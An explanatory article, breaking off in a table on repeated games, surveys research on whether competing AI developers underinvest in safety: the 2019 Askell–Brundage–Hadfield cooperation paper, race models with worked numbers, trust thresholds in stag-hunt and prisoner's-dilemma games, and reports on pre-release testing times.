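# Research by AI companies on cooperation among AI developers

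## The people, documents and concepts involved

Research on cooperation among AI developers is about how companies competing to build advanced artificial intelligence can keep one another from neglecting safety. Between 2018 and 2022, policy researchers at these companies did much of this work, chiefly at OpenAI, the American company that later released ChatGPT. A developer, or lab, is any company or laboratory that builds advanced AI systems. Testing a system and fixing its faults takes time and money, and a developer that spends more on this may fall behind one that spends less. How careful each developer can be without falling behind therefore depends partly on how careful it expects the others to be.

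### The basic concepts

OpenAI said it was worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its Charter, a statement of principles adopted in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The research on cooperation also covered other kinds of AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the central paper of the period, deals with any privately built AI system that could have a large social or economic effect, and its examples include facial recognition and driver assistance.

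Their paper treats safety among competitors as a possible collective action problem, in which all parties would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to do better by not cooperating. Pollution is one of the examples they give. To put hypothetical numbers on it, suppose two factories discharge waste into the same river and draw water from it. A filter costs a factory $3 million a year, and each factory without one adds $2 million a year to the water-cleaning bill of both. If both fit filters, each pays $3 million. If neither does, each pays $4 million. But each factory saves $1 million by going without a filter, whatever the other does. It pays $2 million instead of $3 million if its neighbour has a filter, and $4 million instead of $5 million if its neighbour has none. If both managers try to minimise their own costs, neither fits a filter, so the river is polluted and each factory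 pays $1 million more than if both had fitted one.

In this example, a factory saves money by polluting whatever its neighbour does. This fits the philosopher Jon Elster's definition of a collective action problem, in which each party gains by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". Askell and colleagues loosen that condition so that it depends on what each party expects the others to do. Their definition therefore also covers a manager who would gladly fit a filter if the neighbour did too, but doubts that the neighbour will. Good evidence about the neighbour's plans would be enough to persuade this manager, whereas the two factories in the example need something that changes their costs, such as a fine.

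The definition concerns the interests of the parties, which may differ from the public's. Ending a price war would benefit all the companies in it but not their customers. With pollution and unsafe AI, however, the companies' failure to cooperate also hurts outsiders.

A race to the bottom is a collective action problem that gets worse in steps. One developer speeds up by spending less on safety. This improves its expected place in the race at its rivals' expense, which gives them a reason to make the same cut. Once all of them have done so, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been without any cuts, but every system is riskier.

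Askell and colleagues call their standard for AI companies "responsible development." A developer meets it if most people would tolerate the risk of harm from its system, given how severe the harm could be, and would also accept the evidence behind that risk estimate. In practice, this means testing during development, studying likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system. Developers "cooperate" when they maintain an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and "defect" when they don't.

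The terms "cooperate" and "defect" come from game theory, and both can mislead. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), describes cooperating as taking appropriate precautions while continuing to compete in everything else. Developers can do this without a joint project or even a conversation. Defecting need not involve bad faith, since Askell and colleagues admit that a company could invest too little simply because it failed to foresee the consequences. They also admit that real companies cooperate to varying degrees, which a model with two options leaves out.

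### Earlier work the researchers drew on

The idea that AI developers should cooperate on safety predates OpenAI's research on it. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles*. The fifth, headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed the principles.

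The principle sets out a goal but no means of reaching it, as people who discussed it that summer noticed. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) collected their reactions for the institute. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, thought cooperation would be "quite difficult to police" unless people accepted the principle. The philosopher Susan Schneider pointed to countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. Another philosopher, Patrick Lin, thought researchers first needed a shared culture.

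Two people quoted in Conn's article disagree about why anyone cuts corners, and the disagreement continues in later research. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene called it "really just an act of selfishness", a choice of private gain over the public good. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said that companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor will crush any company that holds back. OpenAI took the second view in its 2019 summary, arguing that even companies that would all prefer to release safe systems may believe they can't if others could beat them to market. Greene's view implies that the remedy is better people, or at least better motives, whereas Musk's implies that what companies can expect of one another also has to change.

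*Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, formalized that second view in a mathematical model of an AI race. They built the model at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks to humanity. Askell and colleagues take the mechanism of the race to the bottom from this model, along with the finding that a front-runner accepts more risk when a competitor is close behind. They also use its notion of enmity, meaning how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. Their paper also cites Allan Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance, which the same institute published in 2018, and Shulman commented on drafts of it.

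Much of the other work they draw on has little to do with AI. It includes the economics of patent races and product liability, studies of repeated games, and the history of industries that tried to police themselves, such as American chemicals and nuclear power. This work is useful because it rests on long experience with real firms, but the paper applies general results from it to AI companies by analogy. The paper contains no data on what any AI company spent on safety, and it explicitly leaves open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem and how bad the problem would be.

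### A policy team inside a developer

Four people recur in this work. Amanda Askell, a philosopher, was a research scientist in ethics and policy at OpenAI, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell*, a profile from those years, lists cooperation among her subjects. Miles Brundage came from the Future of Humanity Institute and, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*, later led OpenAI's Policy Research team and then its AGI Readiness team. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, held a chair at the University of Toronto while advising OpenAI, and the encyclopedia entry *Gillian Hadfield* lists her as senior policy adviser from 2018 to 2023. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, was OpenAI's policy director, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote the 2019 paper. Clark commented on it and signed OpenAI's public summary with Askell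 and Brundage.

The policy work these four published looked more like that of a university institute than the lobbying companies often do under that name. They wrote papers, invited outsiders to workshops and proposed forms of regulation. In 2019, for example, Hadfield and Clark argued for "regulatory markets", in which a government requires AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. Some of the material came from OpenAI's own decisions. Because of concerns about safety and security, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating model, in stages in 2019 and shared it early with a few research partners. The cooperation paper cites this as an experiment in responsible publication that other developers could learn from.

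In its Charter, OpenAI promises to share research on safety, policy and standards, and to cooperate with other institutions. It also says that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. This put the policy team in the awkward position of studying a race in which its employer intended to stay near the front. On the whole, the 2019 paper doesn't go easy on the industry. It opens by claiming that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in making their systems safe, and it finds the existing pressure from customers, courts and regulators weaker than in other industries. Ties to OpenAI may have influenced the proposed remedies, which tend to be things companies can do by agreement or on their own initiative. The paper leaves the proper role of governments and legal institutions for further research.

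### From the Charter to the joint statement

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. The cooperation paper, whose summary OpenAI published on 10 July 2019, quotes that promise as one way to avoid a harmful race.

Outsiders had no good way to tell whether a company was following the Asilomar principles or the many later lists of AI ethics principles. In April 2019, some of the same people held a workshop on this problem. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which resulted from the workshop, set out ways to make a developer's statements verifiable, meaning that others can use evidence to assess whether they are true. One question it aimed to make answerable was whether a developer could check that its competitors follow best practices.

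The report's author list is itself an example of cooperation. Of the 59 authors, ten were at OpenAI, five in Google's research divisions and five at the Future of Humanity Institute. Others came from Intel, think tanks and universities. But according to a footnote, except for the five lead authors, being listed does not imply agreement with everything in the report. The report also did not commit any of the companies to anything.

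In late 2020 a number of early OpenAI employees left, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reports that they left partly because they were concerned that the company, under its chief executive, Sam Altman, was turning too far towards commercial products and away from safety research. In 2021 they started Anthropic, which PBS says has long pitched itself as the more safety-minded of the leading AI companies. Clark was one of its founders. Askell joined the same year, having left OpenAI because she worried that it was not giving safety enough priority, according to the encyclopedia entry *Amanda Askell*. Brundage stayed at OpenAI, and Hadfield continued to advise it.

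People who had worked out together how rival AI developers might come to trust each other later worked for competing companies. Askell and colleagues argue that a collective action problem is worse when the front-runners are close, because each has more to gain by defecting while the others hold back. Anthropic became a close competitor of OpenAI, so their analysis gives reason to think the split made the problem harder. Former colleagues at different companies may also find it easier to believe one another than strangers would.

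The last document of the period was a set of joint recommendations on deploying language models (AI systems that produce text), which OpenAI and two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published on 2 June 2022.

As of December 2026, none of the four is at OpenAI. Askell leads the team at Anthropic that works on the character of its AI model, Claude. Lawfare names her as the primary author of Claude's constitution, a document of more than 20,000 words on the values the company wants the model to have. Clark is Anthropic's Head of Public Benefit and runs the Anthropic Institute, which the company set up to report what it learns about the effects of powerful AI. Hadfield moved to Johns Hopkins University in 2024. According to her website, she is also a part-time visiting researcher at Google, and the Vector Institute lists her as chair of the trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

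Brundage is the only one who no longer works for an AI developer. He left OpenAI in October 2024 (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). In January 2026 he announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates outside audits of the most advanced models. According to Fortune (2026), its founding idea is that AI companies should not be allowed to evaluate their own work.

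The vocabulary of the 2019 paper has outlasted the team, but it now describes a different problem. *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) quotes Clark in its headline. In the same month, a broadcast on the public radio station KLCC (2026) reported researchers saying that no company or country is willing to slow down unless the others do. In the 2019 paper, a developer could cooperate fully and still try to be first, but the problem Clark described seven years later is speed itself, so a developer that cooperates has to slow down somewhat.

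## How competition can lower or raise investment in safety

### What safety costs and what it pays back

Responsible development requires a company to spend time and money on testing. Askell and colleagues add that it also requires collecting and curating data and, in some cases, new technical research to make the system reliable. It limits what the company can sell, too. A self-driving car with a lower top speed is safer but less useful, and a company that won't build a certain kind of facial recognition system, because it could undermine civil liberties, gives up the revenue. All this work also delays the release, and the company loses more from the delay if it had more to gain by being first.

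Companies recover some of what they spend on safety. Customers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for the safe one, and a company with a record of accidents loses business and may face lawsuits or new rules. If markets worked well and everyone knew how much harm to expect from each product, companies would spend the socially optimal amount on safety. In practice, customers often can't judge how safe a product is, and liability law and safety regulation exist partly to make up for that.

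Companies still tend to give too little weight to harm to people who don't buy their products. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. The fault endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' owners, but pedestrians have no influence on what a carmaker earns. Similarly, if no law forbids the misuse of facial recognition and nobody can hold its maker liable, safeguards may cost a company more than they bring in. Microsoft therefore asked for regulation requiring all its competitors to invest in them too.

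### Why the incentives may be weaker for AI

Askell and colleagues give five reasons to think that AI companies feel these pressures less than companies in older industries do.

Customers have little basis for judging the safety of a complex machine learning model, much as passengers can't evaluate aviation software. One reason is that even specialists struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way to judge safety if one failure could be catastrophic.

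An AI developer may not know much more about the safety of its system than outsiders do. If it can't predict how the system will fail, it may be overconfident and spend too little on safety without meaning to cut corners. Regulators who lack the same information can be too strict or too lax.

Much of the harm also falls on third parties. A biased tool for assessing defendants before trial harms the defendants much more than the buyers. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and others could be too large for any company to pay for. A company with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it would lose the same amount in a disaster costing $500 billion as in one costing $10 billion.

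Regulation could correct some of this, but in 2019 little of it was aimed at AI. Writing good rules requires detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to countries with laxer rules. Slow regulators are also poorly equipped to handle systems that fail faster than people can react, like the trading algorithms behind some sudden market crashes.

The remaining, more speculative reason is that a sudden leap in AI progress could put one company years ahead of the rest. The value of such a lead would depend little on what customers thought of the product, and a court can't do much after a catastrophe, so rules that apply before release would matter more than penalties afterwards.

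*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) suggests that the strength of these incentives depends on a company's place in the supply chain. It models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competitors build products on it. In this market, competition generally pushes the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, but the provider may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full value its safety work creates for the product makers. Most developers in the cooperation research are in the provider's position.

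### The advantage of being first

Even a company certain to be first would spend as much on safety as customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile. Competition can lower that spending because it makes speed more valuable, and engineers who test a system could be speeding up its development instead. This can happen even if safety work also helps the company make progress, as long as it helps less than the company's other options.

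Askell and colleagues use business research to explain why being first might benefit a company. The first company can patent its invention or keep it secret, and can make it costly for customers to switch to a competitor. It can also acquire scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do.

But Askell and colleagues concede that the first-mover advantage, on which their argument about competition depends, may be weak or absent. A company that enters later can build on the front-runner's research, see how the market reacts and wait until regulations are clearer. Some of the studies they cite conclude that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If that were true of AI, companies would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Askell and colleagues therefore present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which the first-mover advantage is at least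 moderate.

The argument still applies if companies are racing only to stay ahead of one another, with no final invention that ends the contest, as long as no company's lead is already secure.

Drug makers, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Together these raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. If this is right, competition is dangerous mainly where no such minimum exists. In a footnote, they allow that building a big technical lead may instead be a poor strategy in most races, or that some unidentified factor may restrain drug companies. Either might also restrain AI companies.

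### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 accepts a 30% chance of disaster if it wins, and scores 0.7 lower than it would with no precautions.

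A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The analysis uses a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and call the leader's lead over the second team Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level s. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, and this is also the most it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, or s(1 − e) on average. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

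s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can without losing, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if its lead (Δ) is greater than the enmity (e). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that, at that level, the second team's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, but that would be worth just under 0.1 to it, while letting the leader win is worth exactly 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5), so it doesn't make the cut. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the second team would win with a safety level of just under 0.2, because letting the leader win would be worth only 0.15 to it. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would double the leader's safety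 level to 0.4.

This model has no regulators, but adding one shows what the comparison with drug makers implies. Suppose the law forbids any safety level below 0.6. The second team in the example can then overtake the leader only if the leader's safety level is above 0.7. The leader can therefore still win at 0.7, which is much safer than 0.2 and safer than the law requires.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

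Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no team's capability. If a team with no information lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the team chooses that level, capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), with the same cap.

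Putting numbers into the paper's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every case, but either private or public knowledge can be the most dangerous. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, as in the last column. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner among many teams is then unlikely to be one of the weak ones that take risks.

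Teams are safer when they don't know the standings because each must choose one safety level for every race it might be in. In the first column, a small cut in safety would rarely change who wins, so both teams take every precaution. Once they know the standings, a leader with a lead of only 0.1 sees that the race is close and cuts its safety to 0.1. A leader with a lead of 1.5 can't offset that cut in the average, because safety can't go above 1.

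The result depends heavily on the rules of the race. The teams choose once and can't respond to each other or make agreements. There is one prize, and every reduction in safety raises a team's score by an equal amount. "Information" in this model means knowledge of who is ahead, so the finding is not an argument against letting developers check how careful their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

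"Racing to the Precipice" suggested in 2013 that real teams knew little about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know much more, since they release new models every month or two and can try one another's products. If the paper's analysis is right, this has made the race more dangerous, because the risk rises as teams learn more about where they stand.

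### Later models and an experiment

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which regulating a race isn't always an improvement. Developers either follow safety procedures or ignore them. Those that ignore them work s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. When the final prize is large and close, two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p. Both therefore do better if both are safe when s(1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s.

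To predict what developers actually do, Han and colleagues assume that they imitate whoever is doing best. Safe behaviour then tends to spread only if it pays against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. The unsafe developer's total is three times as large, but subject to the risk of a setback. Safe behaviour wins out when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

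If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that developers behave safely without being forced to. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if all behaved safely, but they drift towards unsafe behaviour, so regulation helps. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that regulation does harm because it slows development when speed is worth the risk.

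That last finding is based on a measure of social welfare that counts only the developers' average payoff. The results for a close prize stay the same when the racers share the damage from a setback, but the measure still leaves out harm to the rest of the public. The companies might accept a one-in-three chance of disaster when no one else would. The case for regulation is also stronger with more competitors, because the zone in which regulation helps grows and the zone in which developers choose safety voluntarily disappears.

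Two of the 2026 models deal with information, and both reach conclusions that differ from the 2013 result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety, there is a growing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The companies race when this risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops and waits out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable.

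In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities was safest, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies can react, which seems closer to the industry, where companies respond to each other over months and years. Even then, a company that is barely ahead still has reason to worry about the one behind it.

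Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers what would happen if every lab published its discoveries immediately. In that ideal case, the race slows to the pace the labs would choose together, because no lab can pull ahead by working faster. In the 2013 model, by contrast, two teams with equal and known capabilities take no precautions, because each can still win everything by cutting its safety. Gan admits that real publication is delayed and incomplete, and that it would also help foreign rivals.

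In Gan's model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions. Gan also finds, as Armstrong and colleagues do, that each lab races harder when there are more labs.

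*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as these models predict, using a game that about 340 people played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

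Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but the 60% and 90% groups behaved alike. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. Those who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, although the statistical support for this varied with the method. This looks much like the step-by-step race to the bottom. However, the researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment. The players were also risking only their own winnings, whereas an AI company puts other people at risk as well.

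### Has competition shortened safety testing?

How long testers get with a new model before its release is one of the few things outsiders can observe. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days for recent evaluations. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for a newer model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources attributed this to OpenAI's wish to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Shorter testing could miss serious risks. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, a source recalls that dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 were discovered only two months into testing.

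However, published figures don't show a steady decline in testing time. The blogger miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model and spot-checking the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It then had about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with another OpenAI model in November 2025. The three weeks for o3 are hard to reconcile with the newspaper's "days", unless some testers got much more time than others.

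Outside testers' time with Anthropic's models fell in the most recent figures. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days in November 2025 and had three working days for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations. Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5 amounted to only about 15 business days.

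These figures cover only models whose testing time was disclosed, so they may not be typical. They also don't show that competition was the cause. Companies now automate much of their testing, and a model that resembles its predecessor may need less of it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, rejects that justification. The reviewer objects that Claude does most of its own evaluation with little human supervision, and considers a few days too short for outsiders to test a model.

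Despite competition, OpenAI abandoned the release of a new model in September 2026, according to the headline of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). On balance, the reports support the claim that commercial pressure reduces testing, at least at OpenAI in early 2025, where people involved said rivals were the reason. They don't support the stronger claim that each round of competition leaves less testing than the one before.

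### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also raise investment in safety, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and others adopt it because they would lose something if they didn't. Published safety techniques can spread this way, and detailed public analyses of risk can improve outside scrutiny of the whole industry. Amodei stresses that the "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe version.

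The account is most specific about hiring. Many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, which Amodei calls X. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done this, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

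If good researchers are scarce and prefer careful employers, a safety practice can make a company faster. Competition would then raise spending on that practice, much as it does among the product makers in Tsoy's model. This possibility challenges the race models. Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety always slows a team down, and Askell and colleagues assume that safety work adds less to speed than other spending would.

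It is hard to tell how strong this effect is. Amodei is describing the strategy of a company that benefits from being thought responsible. He doesn't name a specific practice in the passage about recruits or say how many practices spread. Becoming "much more interested" in a practice is also not the same as adopting it. The mechanism should work best for practices that recruits can see and care about, which may not include the length of outside testing. Anthropic itself gave the British government's testers three working days with Opus 4.6.

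Amodei calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real", and doesn't claim that the race to the top cancels it out. He also acknowledges that a company has more influence on its rivals when it is in the lead, but speeds up the whole field by taking the lead. In the 2013 model, when a careful company narrows a less careful front-runner's lead, the front-runner cuts back on safety.

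### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

One objection to describing AI development as a race is that doing so may make it into one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed the dangers of such language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Fernández Domingos and Han cite them for the point that race rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible AI.

Askell and colleagues see a version of this problem in their own paper. They assume that companies care only about profit. They don't find this plausible, but use it to examine something like the worst case, since other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, nearly always favour safety. However, they warn that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling" and can add to the problem they are trying to solve.

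A manager who keeps hearing that every rival will cut corners has more reason to cut corners too, even if none of the rivals had planned to. Statements like this are common. In September 2026, for instance, industry insiders told the news site Axios that the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*).

Avoiding the word "race" would not remove the first-mover advantage or give testers more time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and restraint can both be stable at middling levels of risk. A company's beliefs about its rival may then decide which happens, so wording could matter if it changes those beliefs. When the risk to the companies themselves is low enough, racing is the only stable outcome, whatever people call it.

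## When cooperation becomes rational for a developer

### Payoffs and trust

Whether a company invests in safety depends partly on what it stands to gain and partly on what it expects its rival to do. Askell and colleagues put both into a game between two companies. Each company either cooperates or defects. The letters in this table stand for what each outcome is worth to one of the companies:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
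|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. On average, cooperating is then worth pa + (1 − p)b and defecting is worth pc + (1 − p)d. Askell and colleagues assume that it is rational to cooperate if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Collecting terms gives p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). Suppose that a is greater than c and d is greater than b, so the company does best by matching its rival. It gains a − c by cooperating with a careful rival and loses d − b by cooperating with a careless one. Cooperating is then the better choice whenever p is above

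p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

This is the company's trust threshold. Askell and colleagues use the term without writing out the formula, but it follows from their condition.

Suppose a company gets a payoff of 4 if it and its rival both cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, 3 if it defects alone and 2 if both defect. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff only if the company thinks the probability that its rival will cooperate is above 2/3. At 70%, it expects 2.8 from cooperating and 2.7 from defecting, so it cooperates. At 60%, it expects 2.4 and 2.6, so it defects, although both companies would be better off if both cooperated. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

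If mutual cooperation is worth 3 and defecting alone is worth 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company certain that its rival will cooperate does better by defecting, so no amount of trust is enough unless the payoffs change. The two polluting factories in the earlier example are in this position. A fine of 1.5 for defecting, for example, would lower c to 2.5 and d to 0.5, making the game a stag hunt with a threshold of 1/2. A fine of more than 2 would make cooperating the better choice whatever the rival did.

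Askell and colleagues point out that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the other way round. It therefore matters a lot which of these games AI companies are playing, and Askell and colleagues don't claim to know. OpenAI describes companies that would all rather release safe systems but fear that others will beat them to market, which sounds more like a stag hunt.

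### The five factors

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, one for each term in the condition. The table shows how a one-point change affects the 2/3 threshold in the stag hunt above.

| Factor | What it means | Change | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The rival seems more likely to cooperate | p rises | 2/3 |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | a rises from 4 to 5 | 1/2 |
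| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | b rises from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone brings in less | c falls from 3 to 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | d falls from 2 to 1 | 1/2 |

More trust can move a company past the threshold without changing the threshold itself. OpenAI suggests that companies can earn trust by being open about what they spend on safety, publicly committing to a high standard and working together on safety benchmarks.

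OpenAI illustrates the other factors with examples from older industries. For shared upside, it mentions Risk Salon, a series of events where fraud and compliance staff from different companies discuss their methods, because all of them gain from managing risk better. Lead-free solder is the example of low exposure. Electronics manufacturers had to switch to it to sell in the European Union, so a manufacturer that switched had little to lose if a competitor didn't. USB connectors illustrate low advantage, since a company that departs from the standard makes a plug that is compatible with almost nothing. American nuclear companies recognized their shared downside after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and they responded by funding their own safety inspector.

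In a footnote, Askell and colleagues restate the factors as letters and write that a company's incentive to cooperate grows as c rises and as b falls. Their own inequality implies the opposite, because b counts towards cooperating and c towards defecting. The main text describes both factors correctly, so they probably swapped the letters.

The four payoffs have equal effects in the table only because of the numbers in the example. In general, a and c matter only if the rival cooperates, so they carry a weight of p, while b and d carry a weight of 1 − p. For a company that gives its rival a 20% chance of cooperating, a one-point rise in b adds four times as much to the expected value of cooperating as a one-point rise in a. Low exposure can even make trust unnecessary. In the example, the threshold falls to zero if b rises to 2, but no increase in a can bring it to zero. When companies deeply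 distrust each other, the best first step is probably to reduce what a company loses by being the only careful one.

Raising the shared harm from mutual defection can backfire. If mutual defection in the earlier prisoner's dilemma becomes a disaster worth −1 instead of 2, a company does best by cooperating when its rival is careless and defecting when its rival is careful. More trust that the rival will be careful then makes the company less careful. Askell and colleagues exclude games of this kind, called anti-coordination games, from their claims about trust. The exclusion matters for AI because warnings of a joint catastrophe could leave each company hoping that the other will be careful, unless something also reduces the reward for defecting alone.

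The factors also affect one another. Askell and colleagues describe a company that underestimates the danger of AI systems and so sees little cost in defecting. A more cautious rival that notices this will trust the company less. It will also expect more harm if the company gets ahead, which lowers the rival's b. If b falls from 0 to −1 in the stag hunt, the rival's threshold rises from 2/3 to 3/4 while its trust falls.

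### Repeated play, spirals and forgiveness

Real companies make this choice many times. Suppose the two companies in the prisoner's dilemma play repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, so that the game lasts five rounds on average. "Cooperating" now means cooperating until the rival defects and then defecting for good, and "defecting" means defecting in every round. Dividing each expected total by five gives an average per round:

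| Outcome for the company | Played once | Repeated, average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (a) | 3 | 3 |
| It cooperates alone (b) | 0 | 1.6 |
| It defects alone (c) | 4 | 2.4 |
| Both defect (d) | 2 | 2 |

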